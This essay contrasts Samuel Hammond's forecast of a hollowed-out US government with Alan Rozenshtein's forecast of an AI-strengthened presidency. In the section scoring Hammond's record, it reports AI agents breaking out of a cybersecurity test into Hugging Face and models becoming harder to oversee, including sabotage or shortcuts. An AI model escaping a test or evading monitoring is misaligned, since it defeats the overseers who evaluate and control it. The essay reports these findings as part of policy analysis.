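# Forecasts that AI will weaken or strengthen the administrative state

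## The administrative state, state capacity and the narrow corridor

The administrative state is the set of agencies and officials that carry out laws by collecting taxes, paying benefits, issuing licenses, inspecting workplaces and deciding individual cases. Policy writers disagree about how advanced AI will affect it. In *AI and Leviathan* (2023), an essay for the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, Samuel Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken relative to the rest of society. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein expects AI to concentrate power in the American presidency to a degree no earlier technology allowed.

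Hammond bases his account of what is at stake on the work of the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who argue that freedom survives only where a government and its people are both strong. Their theory provides a common framework for the two forecasts, but applying it first requires explaining what agencies do and what it means for a government to be capable.

### Audits, appeals and three kinds of capacity

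A tax audit is an example of the administrative state acting on a citizen. Software compares a person's tax return with what employers and banks have reported, and a mismatch prompts a letter asking for receipts. An officer reviews the reply and either closes the case or sends a bill, which the taxpayer can contest. Parts of this process already run without an officer at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes an IRS system that automatically opens audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a subsidy for low earners. According to the paper, the system targets these returns because they are simple enough for fixed rules to handle. As a result, claimants are audited at a high rate and the audits fall heavily on Black single mothers, while auditing the complicated returns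 of the rich still requires a skilled person.

When an agency refuses a disability claim, the claimant can ask it to reconsider and then request a hearing. An official reads the medical file, listens to the claimant and writes a decision with reasons. Each case takes hours of a trained official's time, and the agency has little control over how many people appeal.

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. Scholars often measure it by tax revenue as a share of national income, which ranges from close to 50 percent in western and northern Europe to under 10 percent in many countries of sub-Saharan Africa. But this single figure doesn't distinguish between the abilities a state needs for different jobs. In *The Narrow Corridor*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2019) say a strong state's jobs are to control violence, enforce laws and provide public services. Capacity to serve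 means paying the right benefit to the right person on time, or running a school. Capacity to regulate means getting firms and individuals to follow rules, from pollution limits to tax law. Capacity to coerce means finding people, watching them, and detaining or punishing them.

A government can have a lot of one kind of state capacity and little of another. Few doubt the Chinese government's capacity to coerce, yet Acemoglu and Robinson point out that it had banned illegal school fees five times since 2005, and that parents in Beijing went on paying them. An agency that could audit millions of people overnight but took two years to hear an appeal would be similarly uneven. Much of the disagreement about AI arises because forecasters have different kinds of capacity in mind. Those who expect collapse are mostly thinking of services and regulation, while those who expect domination are thinking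 of surveillance and enforcement, so both could be right about the same country.

### The corridor

Acemoglu and Robinson present their theory as a diagram, with the power of the state on the vertical axis and the power of society on the horizontal axis. The power of the state includes both the capability of its institutions and the strength of the elites who control them. The power of society is everyone else's ability to organize, act together and hold rulers in check, whether through elections, unions and protests or through older norms against anyone becoming too powerful.

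They borrow the word Leviathan from Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who named his all-powerful state after a sea monster. The Despotic Leviathan, high on the state axis and low on the society axis, is a strong state that society cannot restrain. Their example is China. The Absent Leviathan, in the opposite corner, is a state too weak to keep order, enforce law or provide public services. Their example is the Tiv, a people of Nigeria who long lived without a central state. The corridor is the band between the two, where state and society are both strong and neither overpowers the other. A state inside it is a Shackled Leviathan, such as the United States or Britain. The corridor does not reach the bottom left of the diagram, where both sides are very weak. People there cannot control a ruler once one emerges, so they face a choice between despotism and no state at all.

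A country can have an Absent Leviathan and still have ministries, ambassadors and a parliament, as Lebanon does. Its parliament met only twice in 2013 and passed two laws, one of which extended its own members' terms. When the country's main landfill closed in July 2015, the government had no alternative ready and trash piled up in Beirut. Religious communities supply the health care and electricity that the state does not, and some groups have their own armed forces. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the communities keep the state weak because each fears another would capture a capable one, not because the Lebanese lack the know-how to build it.

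Inside the corridor, the state and society each grow stronger in response to the other. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run as fast as she can to stay in place. As officials take on new tasks, citizens organize to control how they perform them. Because citizens believe they can control the government, they cooperate with it by answering its questions and paying its taxes, which raises its capacity further. In their lecture slides *The Narrow Corridor to Liberty*, Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of Sweden in the 1930s, where a coalition of workers and farmers, later joined by parts of the business community, built a much larger welfare state while increasing society's control over it. The economist Friedrich Hayek had warned that such welfare states would lead to serfdom. Acemoglu and Robinson answer that a bigger state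 is safe as long as society's power grows with it.

### Why a wide gap stays wide

*Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?* (Acemoglu and Robinson 2022) uses a game between two players to explain why societies stay in one region of the diagram or another. The elite holds state capacity $s$ and society holds its own capacity $x$, each between 0 and 1. Both capacities decay at a constant rate $\delta$, so each player has to keep investing to maintain its capacity. From time to time the players fight over the country's income, and the winner takes all of it. The elite wins if $s \ge x + \sigma$, where $\sigma$ is a random term representing luck.

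A little more capacity raises a player's chance of winning by an amount written $h(x-s)$. This gain is the same for both players, largest when they are level, and smaller as they draw apart. Suppose luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the players are level, adding 0.05 of capacity raises a player's chance of winning from 50 to about 60 percent. For a player who trails by 0.5, the same increase raises it from roughly 0.6 to 1.2 percent. The leader in that contest also has almost nothing to gain.

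There is also a penalty for being small. Below a threshold $\gamma$, each unit of new capacity costs extra, and the surcharge grows as capacity falls. A tax service needs trained, paid and supervised staff in place before it collects much, and a protest movement needs organizations before it can fill a square. Put together, society's capacity changes over time according to

$$\dot{x} = \max\{(c_x')^{-1}(h(x-s) - \max\{\gamma_x - x,\,0\}),\,0\} - \delta$$

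where $c_x'$ is the marginal cost of investing. In words, society invests up to the point where the gain, less any surcharge for being small, equals the cost of one more unit, and then decay takes its share. The same equation with the letters swapped governs the elite.

The game has three stable resting points. If the players start with similar capacities, both keep investing until they reach the maximum, $x = s = 1$. This is the inclusive state, the formal counterpart of the Shackled Leviathan. If the elite starts well ahead, society gains little from investing and finds it increasingly hard, so it stops and its capacity decays to zero. If society starts well ahead, the same happens to the state.

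The elite in a despotic state also stops short of maximum capacity. With no opponent left, it builds capacity only until the gain from another unit just covers its upkeep. In this model, despotic states therefore end up with less capacity than inclusive ones. Despotism and state absence persist only when the players are fairly impatient. If they care enough about the distant future, every starting point leads to the inclusive state.

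Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the game with the histories of Prussia, Montenegro and Switzerland. In Brandenburg-Prussia, Frederick William I won a six-year grant of 530,000 thalers from the Estates, the representative assemblies, in 1653, along with the right to collect it through his own officials. He used this bureaucracy to tax without the Estates' consent and strip them of their militias, and by 1659 they had retreated to local affairs. In Montenegro, the clans were stronger than the ruler. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and a clansman assassinated him in 1860. The Swiss cantons fought local lords and their Habsburg backers over land and the right to choose their own judges. The cantons' assemblies and the local lords were closer to evenly matched, and Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that the state the cantons built collected about 10 percent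 of national income in 1860, against 5 percent in Prussia. The Swiss figure is uncertain because central revenue was only about 1.8 percent of national income, and they infer the rest from the ratio of local to federal taxes a century and more later.

The weaker side's retreat matters most for a forecast about AI, because it can make a temporary advantage permanent. Acemoglu said in MIT News' *The permanent struggle for liberty* that the longer a despotic state lasts, "the more self-reinforcing it becomes." But the model combines serving, regulating and coercing into the single number $s$, so it cannot represent a government that loses the ability to run a benefits office while gaining the ability to track everyone who visits one.

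### Where a technology enters the picture

A new technology can move a country across the diagram by strengthening one side. In ancient Greece, expensive bronze weapons belonged to the elite, but by the eighth century BCE cheap iron had begun to arm ordinary citizens, who could then resist their own aristocrats as well as foreign armies. Railroads and the telegraph strengthened the state. Hammond's essay for the Foundation for American Innovation cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who compared places that the two networks reached at different times between 1817 and 1905. They found that the federal bureaucracy grew as politicians became able to monitor distant agents. Where monitoring was difficult, government stayed small and relied on personal trust.

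Two ideas help explain how information technology shifts power. One is legibility, the political scientist James C. Scott's term for how far a government can see and measure what people do. When a householder pays a plumber in cash, the tax agency has to rely on the plumber to report it, but a card payment leaves a record at a bank. Bullock and colleagues note that the move from cash to electronic payments has helped suppress gray and black markets in countries such as India. They add that cryptocurrencies have opened new routes for laundering money, even though their transaction ledgers are public.

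Legibility also depends on consent. Lebanon has not held a census since 1932, because a new count would reopen the division of offices among Christians, Sunnis, Shia and Druze. In China, where citizens have less power to refuse, the future premier Li Keqiang called the country's GDP figures "man-made and unreliable" in 2007. Sensors and software can get around some of that reluctance, since a camera doesn't need the cooperation of the people it films. It is unclear how much of a government's knowledge still depends on honest answers, and this matters a great deal for the AI forecasts.

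The other idea is the economist Ronald Coase's account of transaction costs, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, monitoring and enforcing agreements. Coase argued that companies exist because hiring employees can be cheaper than negotiating a new contract for every task. Hammond extends the argument to governments. A factory and the thousands of people who breathe its smoke could in principle bargain over a price for clean air, but nobody could organize the negotiation, so the government taxes the smoke instead.

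If AI agents can search, bargain and check compliance for almost nothing, some of that reasoning no longer holds, and private arrangements could take over work that agencies now do. Lower costs also make it easier for citizens to organize, which moves a country to the right on the diagram. They also help officials monitor citizens and political leaders monitor officials.

A technology could also change the width of the corridor. In their slides, Acemoglu and Robinson list four influences on width: whether the economy relies on forced labor, whether global trade draws a country into industry or into mining and farming, how strong the international human rights movement is, and how much the system of sovereign states helps keep rulers in power. None of these is a technology, but the formal model suggests how one might affect width. A tool that made it easy to rebuild an organization from almost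 nothing would lower the threshold $\gamma$, so that a side could fall further behind and still recover. The corridor would narrow if rulers had a tool to break up every new association as soon as it formed, because that would raise society's threshold.

The effect of any such push depends on where a country starts. Acemoglu and Robinson show that the same boost to state power can lift a weak state into the corridor or push a balanced one out of it into despotism. Of two countries with equally strong societies, the one with the stronger state is more likely to become despotic. A surveillance system that helped a government like Lebanon's collect taxes could therefore do lasting harm in a country near the corridor's upper edge, and the direction in which AI could push a society out of the corridor may differ from place to place.

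## Samuel Hammond's forecast of a hollowed-out US government

Hammond published the three parts of *AI and Leviathan* in August and September 2023. He argues that American government took its present shape when transaction costs were high, and that AI is about to bring them down. If the government changes little, he expects private organizations to take over much of its work. His claim is about the government's strength relative to that of firms, neighborhoods and individuals, so the government would weaken if they improved faster, even if an agency bought AI and got better at its job.

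### From X-ray glasses to techno-feudalism

The first part, for the Foundation for American Innovation, opens with a thought experiment in which cheap glasses go on sale that let anyone see through walls and clothing, and that work on old photographs too. A wearer might notice a friend's thyroid tumor early, but nobody has any privacy left. Hammond describes three possible responses. People can drop their norms and get used to nudity, they can protect themselves with lead underwear and shielded walls, or the state can restrict the glasses and send inspectors to find them. He rejects the idea that everyone will agree not to use the glasses, because each person gains from a pair whatever the others do.

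The glasses stand for AI's ability to pull information out of noise. Software can identify people by their walk, recover typed text from the sound of the keys and use Wi-Fi signals to see into a room. Hammond thinks the United States has already run a smaller version of the experiment. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, it fortified its airports and expanded surveillance under the Patriot Act. People got used to these measures, which stayed in place after the fear faded. He expects AI to create comparable risks in shops, parks and offices, so more places will work like airports, where people give up some rights to get in.

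In the second part, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond explains why he expects private owners to run such places. He builds on Coase's idea that firms, and by extension governments, exist because transaction costs are high. In a 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, he gave examples of how AI lowers those costs. An AI agent that does exactly what its owner asks, works all day and steals nothing needs no supervisor. A language model can recognize that a player who says "unalived" means "murdered", which a filter that bans certain words would miss. The game company Activision had announced that it would use such models to police voice chat.

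Cheaper monitoring could help officials as much as anyone else, so Hammond's forecast depends on two further premises. The first is that constitutional rights limit the government's use of it. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination would let a defendant refuse the test, but it wouldn't bind a private employer. Although a federal law bars most employers from requiring lie detector tests, Hammond thinks it would become unenforceable once a secret recording of someone's face was enough to test them. The second premise is that private organizations adopt AI much faster than agencies do. He thinks the two premises together suggest "a net weakening of liberal governments relative to the rest of society."

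Hammond calls the result techno-feudalism. Government shrinks to a few core tasks or breaks up, and private landlords, platforms and associations supply security and other public goods to people who accept their terms. A resident's rights depend on which gated community or company town has admitted her, much as a medieval tenant's rights depended on whose land he lived on. Hammond sees attractions in this, because a private body can exclude troublemakers, compete on reputation and bind itself by contract, and an unhappy customer can leave. Others use the word as an accusation, including the economist Yanis Varoufakis in his 2023 book of that title. Brad Littlejohn, in *The Rise of Techno-feudalism*, applies it to present-day American politics, where he thinks it is uncertain whether the government or a large technology company would win a direct confrontation.

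### The default scenario, 2024 to 2045

In the third part, written for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond gives a timeline of what he expects if the US government hardly changes. From 2024 to 2027, he expects most content on the internet to become synthetic, with the news media and Hollywood the first to fight back. Companies use language models for paperwork and compliance, which affects jobs much as corporate downsizing did in the late 1990s. Several weakly agentic AIs leak onto the internet and spread malware. Countries rush to nationalize computing and telecommunications infrastructure, and people move their conversations to private channels that check whether users are human. Scientific progress also begins to accelerate.

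Samuel Hammond forecasts that from 2028 to 2031, a general AI arrives that can pass for a human on most tasks. It learns a job by watching someone do it, and more and more office workers lose their jobs. A few companies pass trillion-dollar valuations while other assets become worthless, and nobody can build data centers fast enough to meet demand. AI lobbyists flood congressional offices with emails and with calls in the local accent. The federal government requires safety evaluations for the most powerful models, and these models turn out to be easy to control.

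In Hammond's forecast, the agencies begin to fail between 2032 and 2035. Lifesaving drugs and devices wait in a growing backlog at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), so patients turn to gray markets and states pass laws that bypass federal approval. Income shifts from wages to capital, AI accountants route it through convoluted partnerships, and the IRS collects less and audits a much smaller share of returns. AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts, which start sorting disputes by type, and much civil and commercial law moves to private arbitration, where an AI judge can rule in an afternoon. The government still sends human inspectors to farms and workplaces, but consumers trust AI underwriters that monitor safety continuously more than they trust the inspectors. Hammond thinks high-trust countries with parliamentary systems could reform their civil services in time. In the United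 States, the Senate filibuster, court challenges, procurement rules and public sector unions delay reform.

In Hammond's forecast, capable robots arrive between 2036 and 2039. Nursing, teaching and policing become more expensive relative to everything machines now make, so local governments must pay more or automate. Many families leave public schools for home-based groups and boarding schools that use AI tutors. Neighborhoods buy drones and link their doorbell cameras into private surveillance networks. The federal government increasingly contracts out its functions.

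After 2040, many cities give up their charters and reincorporate as company towns, which raise money from investors and pay for security out of land rents. Checkpoints scan cars entering a city for contraband and record their occupants. Outside these enclaves, much of the country is anarchic. The scenario ends near 2045 in a private city in California, where engineers are about to switch on a superintelligence and no government can stop them. Hammond argues more broadly that weaker AI could destroy the institutions people would need to control stronger AI.

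### The record to December 2026

Hammond called the scenario informed speculation. He gave no probabilities and few quantities, so scoring his predictions takes judgment. The first period has a year left, but so far his predictions about the technology have been more accurate than those about how governments would respond to it.

Hammond's forecast about leaking agents was nearly right. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluator METR found, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), that about 700 agents joined the attack. They were more capable than the systems Hammond had in mind, and they escaped from a company's own test instead of spreading from computer to computer like a worm. His forecast about science was, if anything, too cautious for mathematics.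 On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026).

He was also right that publishers would fight. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, according to the Authors Alliance in *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). But his phrase "twilight of copyright" looks premature. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated books, and a federal appeals court ruled in September 2026 that a legal search company's use of a rival's case summaries to train its tool was not fair use, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

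The rush to nationalize has not happened in the United States. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) that, by late October 2026, five technology companies had committed more than that amount in future spending, mostly on data centers and what goes into them. Nationalization is still only being proposed in opinion essays. In August, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026) argued that the US should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them.

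Other entries for the period are too vague to score. There is no agreed measure of how much of the internet is synthetic, and Hammond did not say how large a move to private channels would confirm his forecast. Language models have spread through companies as he expected, but testing the comparison with 1990s downsizing requires job figures that separate the effect of AI from other effects on employment.

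Some later developments in Hammond's timeline have begun early. He forecast a shortage of data centers, energy and capital for 2028 to 2031, and the race to secure them is already well under way. AI-drafted claims are reaching courts and public offices years before his date of 2032 to 2035. He expected the government to depend on technology contractors in the late 2030s, but the US military already relies on them in combat. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the 2026 war on Iran, Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Hammond treats such dependence as a symptom of weakness, but a government can still use coercive power that contractors supply.

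Hammond's prediction about control looks the most clearly wrong. He wrote that alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, would get easier as models grew. The UK AI Security Institute concluded in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee. This also matters for his forecast about government, because his transaction-cost argument relies on agents that do exactly what their owners ask. If owners have to watch their agents for sabotage or shortcuts, monitoring costs return. Hammond also expected legal risk to drive the most ambitious open-source projects underground, but Amazon released a model with downloadable weights on December 1, 2026, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

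It is too early to judge the date of 2029 for human-level AI, although progress has been fast. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on real freelance projects. The best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of them when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its own model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Hammond places the collapse of FDA approval and safety inspection, the flight from public schools and the company towns years in the future. A low IRS audit rate would not by itself confirm his forecast, since staff shortages can also lower the rate.

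### Railroads, telegraphs and a growing bureaucracy

Hammond's historical evidence fits poorly with his conclusion, because in the study of railroads and telegraphs that he cites, cheaper monitoring made the federal government grow.

*State Capacity as an Organizational Problem* (Mastrorocco and Teso, 2026) uses personnel records from 1817 to 1905 from the Official Register, a government publication that listed federal employees' names, locations, jobs and salaries every two years. According to Kellogg Insight's *How the Railroad Laid the Tracks for Modern Government* (2024), the study leaves out the postal service, then the largest department. The rest of the civilian executive branch added an average of 235 jobs a year from 1817 to 1859, and more than 3,000 a year from 1881 to 1889. In the early decades, staff from some Washington offices could visit their local outposts only once a year,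 so officials hired people whom friends or party colleagues vouched for. This method is much harder to use when filling fifty jobs than when filling one.

Railroads tended to go where the economy was growing, and the government might have opened offices in those places anyway. To get around this, the economists calculated the travel time between Washington and every county for each decade from 1820 to 1900. They then compared counties that gained similar amounts of local track and similar access to markets, but had different reductions in travel time to Washington. A new line hundreds of miles away could cut days from one county's trip to the capital and leave another's unchanged. As a check, they repeated the test with travel times to other large cities and found no effect on federal presence.

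A shorter trip to Washington made a county more likely to have federal officials. If travel times had never improved, the share of counties with federal officials would have been 7.3 percentage points lower in 1860 and 14.5 points lower by 1900. The 14.5-point drop is 24 percent of the share observed in 1905, which was therefore about 60 percent.

The pattern of growth suggests that monitoring was the reason. The effect came mainly from tax offices, and tax collectors are hard to supervise and easy to corrupt. Better-connected counties were more likely to get officials with managerial duties, which suggests that Washington delegated more once it could check on its staff. Staff turnover fell, and fewer people in the same office shared a surname. After the Civil War, faster travel was also associated with hiring more Southern-born workers, whom federal officials had reason to distrust.

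Mastrorocco and Teso acknowledge that cheaper communication could also have enlarged the government by letting managers in Washington solve problems that local staff could not, but they think this explanation is hard to square with the greater delegation. The war and the debt it left also pushed the government to grow, and Teso told Kellogg Insight that no single mechanism explains a century of change. Mastrorocco and Teso found similar effects for the telegraph in their earlier working paper, which Hammond quotes.

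Private organizations' access to AI can't explain why it would weaken the government when railroads and telegraphs helped it grow. Firms used those technologies too, and they also grew. Mastrorocco and Teso cite research showing that owners who can monitor better expand their companies, and that firms invest more in a plant when the trip from headquarters gets shorter. Easier monitoring seems to favor large hierarchies, whether public or private. Hammond told The Cognitive Revolution that road and telegraph networks had made it easier to build a federal bureaucracy, and in his essay he left open whether AI would enlarge or shrink it.

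A better answer is that AI might lower the cost of bargaining as well as supervision. A railroad helped a manager inspect a distant office, but it did little to help ten thousand strangers agree on a contract. Still, by Coase's logic, a task leaves government only if private agreement becomes cheaper than government administration. Suppose a city spends \$1 million a year administering a tax on smoke, and a negotiated settlement between factories and residents would cost \$100 million. If AI cuts the cost of bargaining by 95 percent, the settlement costs \$5 million, and the tax still costs less. If AI also halves the cost of running the tax, to \$500,000, the settlement has to become another ten times cheaper just to match it.

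Some obstacles to private agreement would remain even if bargaining were effortless. A landowner could still hold out for a higher price, and a resident could refuse to pay for clean air and breathe it anyway. Hammond accepts that national defense and basic legal institutions come close to being public goods like clean air. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) takes a more optimistic view of elected government, arguing that democratic institutions can go on supplying public goods and redistributing wealth peacefully even in the far future.

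The blog post *the black chord* (readsfast, 2026) raises a more practical doubt. People are still bad at choosing whom to hire or work with, and an AI agent would learn this skill slowly because it takes so long to find out whether a partnership was good.

### Legal limits and slow adoption

Because the transaction-cost argument is undecided, the forecast depends heavily on its premises about law and adoption. The legal premise is weaker than the lie detector example suggests. The Fifth Amendment lets a suspect refuse to answer, but it does not stop an agency from reading what it already holds. The US Treasury's financial crimes unit receives roughly 4 million reports of suspicious activity a year and reads almost none of them, according to *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, an episode of the podcast Complex Systems. At an hour each, reading them all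 would occupy about 2,000 full-time staff. A language model could read them without any new law or data. The political scientist Yascha Mounk said more generally on his own podcast that laws against large-scale surveillance of innocent people can stop working without being changed.

These reports also show how private monitoring can strengthen the state, because banks watch their customers and pass on what they find. Hammond expects constitutional rights to push the most intrusive monitoring into private hands, but officials may be able to demand or buy the results.

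He has better evidence that the government adapts slowly. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, he pointed out that the United States has no national identity card, that its core administrative laws date from the 1940s and that the IRS runs on systems from the Kennedy years. He argued that agencies have relied more and more on fixed procedures since the 1970s, and that each procedure gives opponents something to challenge in court. New York spent more than three years getting approval for a congestion charge.

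But Hammond's account of why AI will spread quickly through business applies to agencies too. Older automation required a company to redesign its work around the machine. A general AI can watch an employee and take over the task as it stands, which is why he joked that human-level AI would probably arrive before the last fax machine disappeared. That ability would help in an office full of fax machines and old forms. He conceded that Microsoft, the government's biggest supplier of information technology, could put AI on officials' computers almost at once, and that a statistician might soon produce the monthly jobs report by pressing a button. However, he doubted that agencies would then move the statistician to more useful work, as a company would.

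So the obstacles are mostly legal and political, and a determined administration can remove some of them or add new ones. On a panel published by Lawfare, James Grimmelmann said that the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, had dismantled the two federal teams most in step with modern software practice. This made the government less able to adapt, but through a quick decision by people in power rather than the paralysis Hammond describes. Agencies can also adopt AI at different rates. A government whose military uses AI to select targets while its benefits office waits years for new software fits neither a forecast of general decline nor one of general strength.

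### What Hammond changed by 2026

Hammond later put more weight on the ways AI strengthens the state. In the Center for Humane Technology's *The Narrow Path*, he said AI strengthens both state and society, giving security agencies more data and individuals the powers of an intelligence officer. He still thought society's computing power could overwhelm the government's. But he said some kind of surveillance state was probably inevitable, and that the open question was how to limit and govern it.

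Hammond returned to the subject in February 2026 on *ForeCast*, a podcast from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He repeated much of his 2023 argument, including that falling transaction costs push toward privatizing the nation-state and that courts and regulators face something like a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of requests brings down a computer system. He now also argues that perfect enforcement of existing laws, meaning the detection and punishment of nearly every breach, would be effectively totalitarian. A speed limit is tolerable partly because most drivers who exceed it slightly are never punished, and a camera on every road would make the same limit much harsher. This adds a new danger to his 2023 scenario, in which agencies could enforce only a small fraction of their rules.

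In the interview, Hammond also asks whether twentieth-century welfare states were a product of the technology of their time, and suggests that countries with human-level AI might look more like Dubai than Denmark. In 2023, he compared Denmark to a mutual insurer, which its customers own, and Singapore to a company with shareholders. He predicted that future cities would be company towns on the Singapore model, and the Dubai comparison extends the idea to whole countries. According to readsfast, he has some sympathy for this kind of arrangement, in which people state their preferences and choose among products instead of taking part in politics.

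Dubai is a poor example of a weak state. It belongs to the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy, and in 2023 Hammond grouped Gulf monarchies with police states. Dubai's government is highly capable and residents have little formal power over it, which places it nearer the Despotic Leviathan than the Absent one on Acemoglu and Robinson's diagram. A listener commenting on Forethought's newsletter objected more harshly that the Emirates are probably backing a militia in Sudan's civil war that, by some estimates, killed about 60,000 people in the city of El Fasher.

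## Alan Rozenshtein's forecast of a presidency strengthened by AI

Rozenshtein first gave *The Unitary Artificial Executive* as a lecture at the University of Toledo in October 2025. Perfect enforcement, which worried Hammond by 2026, was already central to it. Rozenshtein came away from his time as a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division thinking that the federal bureaucracy was close to ungovernable. Offices kept information to themselves, and civil servants had wide freedom because nobody could supervise millions of them. He expects AI to change this within a few years, mostly with existing tools.

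Hammond compares the government's strength with that of everyone outside it, while Rozenshtein compares the president's power with that of Congress, the courts and the government's own staff. A president could become stronger relative to all of them even while the government as a whole became weaker relative to private companies, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other.

Rozenshtein describes five ways AI would strengthen the presidency. Emergency powers, perfect enforcement, mass propaganda and secret military AI would expand what a president can do. The fifth is a cognitive proxy, an AI system that would tighten the president's control over how officials use their existing powers by applying the president's preferences to decisions throughout the government.

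### From collecting data to acting on it

All five depend on what Rozenshtein calls a pipeline of collection, analysis and execution. For collection, he cites Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that has more than 60 billion images and sells to federal and state police. He also cites the military's Maven system, which lets 20 people do work that used to take 2,000. For analysis, his examples include FINRA, the financial industry's self-regulator, whose software monitors 600 billion transactions a day, and FBI programs that rank thousands of telephone tips by threat and credibility. For execution, he cites the federal cybersecurity agency, whose systems automatically block more than a billion suspicious network connections a year.

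None of these examples covers every stage from a sensor to a penalty against a named person. Software from companies such as Palantir can connect the stages by combining databases from dozens of agencies, but mistakes are more serious at some stages than at others, and wrongly canceling a visa can do far more harm to someone than wrongly blocking a network connection.

### Emergencies, propaganda and secret systems

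In an emergency, presidents gain extra powers from the Constitution and from laws such as the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and courts usually defer to them. Rozenshtein argues that these powers were limited because emergencies were rare and eventually ended. AI could make attacks on power grids, banks and water systems so frequent that the country is always in an emergency. More than 40 declared national emergencies are already in effect. In his scenario, a president responds to a cyberattack by ordering AI to monitor network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack ends within 48 hours, but the monitoring continues and can be used in the next emergency.

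Information dominance means filling public debate with the government's own messages. The First Amendment limits how the government can restrict other people's speech, but the Supreme Court has held that it doesn't restrict the government's own. Until now, sending more messages required more staff and money. Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027. In his scenario, an Ohio parent worried about safety reads that a congressional investigation threatens police funding, alongside fake local crime statistics. A law student next door, who cares about civil liberties, reads that the same investigation undermines due process. The White House also persuades social media companies to show fewer posts about the hearings.

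This mechanism has weaknesses. Officials can still violate the First Amendment if they coerce, rather than persuade, a company to bury someone else's speech. The president's opponents can also generate personalized messages for almost nothing. Political parties, media companies and rich donors might match the government's volume, though Rozenshtein assumes that private speakers couldn't.

The "double black box" is a phrase from the law professor Ashley Deeks. The inner box is an AI system whose decisions even its designers can't fully explain, and the outer box is the secrecy around national security. Members of Congress would need to get through both to learn why the military had acted, and they might be too late to stop it. In Rozenshtein's example, foreign software probes the electrical grid at 3:47 a.m., and within a second a US military AI chooses a counterattack under authority that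 commanders granted in advance. Three minutes after the probe, the AI has disrupted the other country's air defenses and power grids, but the president doesn't hear about it until breakfast.

A president who learns of a military operation only after software has ordered it has not gained much personal control. The executive branch has become more powerful relative to Congress and the courts, but the software and whoever wrote its instructions made the decision.

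### When every breach is punished

No government has come close to enforcing all its laws perfectly, because governments have far more rules than officers. Police ignore small offenses, prosecutors choose cases, and agencies concentrate on the worst violators. In *Heckler v. Chaney* and similar cases, the Supreme Court held that courts should usually not review an agency's decision not to enforce a rule, since agencies have to ration their resources. Because officials had to choose which cases to pursue, they could also show mercy and allow for circumstances that a rule's drafters hadn't foreseen.

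If AI makes violations easy to detect, officials will have to defend any decision to leave one unpunished. The Constitution requires the president to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed." Rozenshtein thinks a president could read this as permission to enforce every law fully, or even as a duty to do so. A court might find it hard to object to software that treats identical violations alike, since human officers often don't.

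Rozenshtein's main example is a system that finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and issues an order against each of them. But immigration enforcement also requires agents, detention space and hearings, which the software doesn't supply, however many people it identifies. Perfect enforcement is likely to come sooner where the penalty is a fine or a stopped payment, because a computer can impose those without agents in the field.

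Full enforcement also makes a law harsher even if its text stays the same. Suppose drivers break a traffic rule a million times a year, police catch 1 percent of the breaches, and the fine is \$500. The state collects \$5 million, and each breach costs a driver \$5 on average. If cameras then catch every breach, and drivers respond by breaking the rule 90 percent less often, the state issues 100,000 fines instead of 10,000 and collects \$50 million. The total punishment is ten times higher despite better compliance. To restore the old average cost of a breach, legislators would have to cut the fine to \$5.

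Rozenshtein argues that Congress set many harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would skip minor cases. To lower the penalties, Congress would have to pass a new law, which the president can veto, while the president can enforce existing laws more thoroughly without new legislation. A president who can detect every breach also doesn't have to punish them all. If almost everyone has broken some rule, officials can single out opponents and truthfully say that each one is guilty.

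A car recall is a small real example of a patchily enforced rule becoming a fully enforced one. In October 2020, Tesla gave some cars running its Full Self-Driving software the ability to roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 miles per hour. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with NHTSA, the US car safety regulator, lists the conditions, which are roughly those in which a police officer might let a human driver go. The driver had to turn the feature on, visibility had to be good, and every road at the intersection needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby.

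Officials from the regulator met Tesla twice in January 2022, and the day after the second meeting Tesla decided to disable the feature on all 53,822 cars, which it did through a wireless software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the feature, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues," as Insurance Journal (2022) reported. A year later, the regulator pressed Tesla into recalling 362,758 cars, partly because the software didn't always obey speed limits, according to Fortune (2023).

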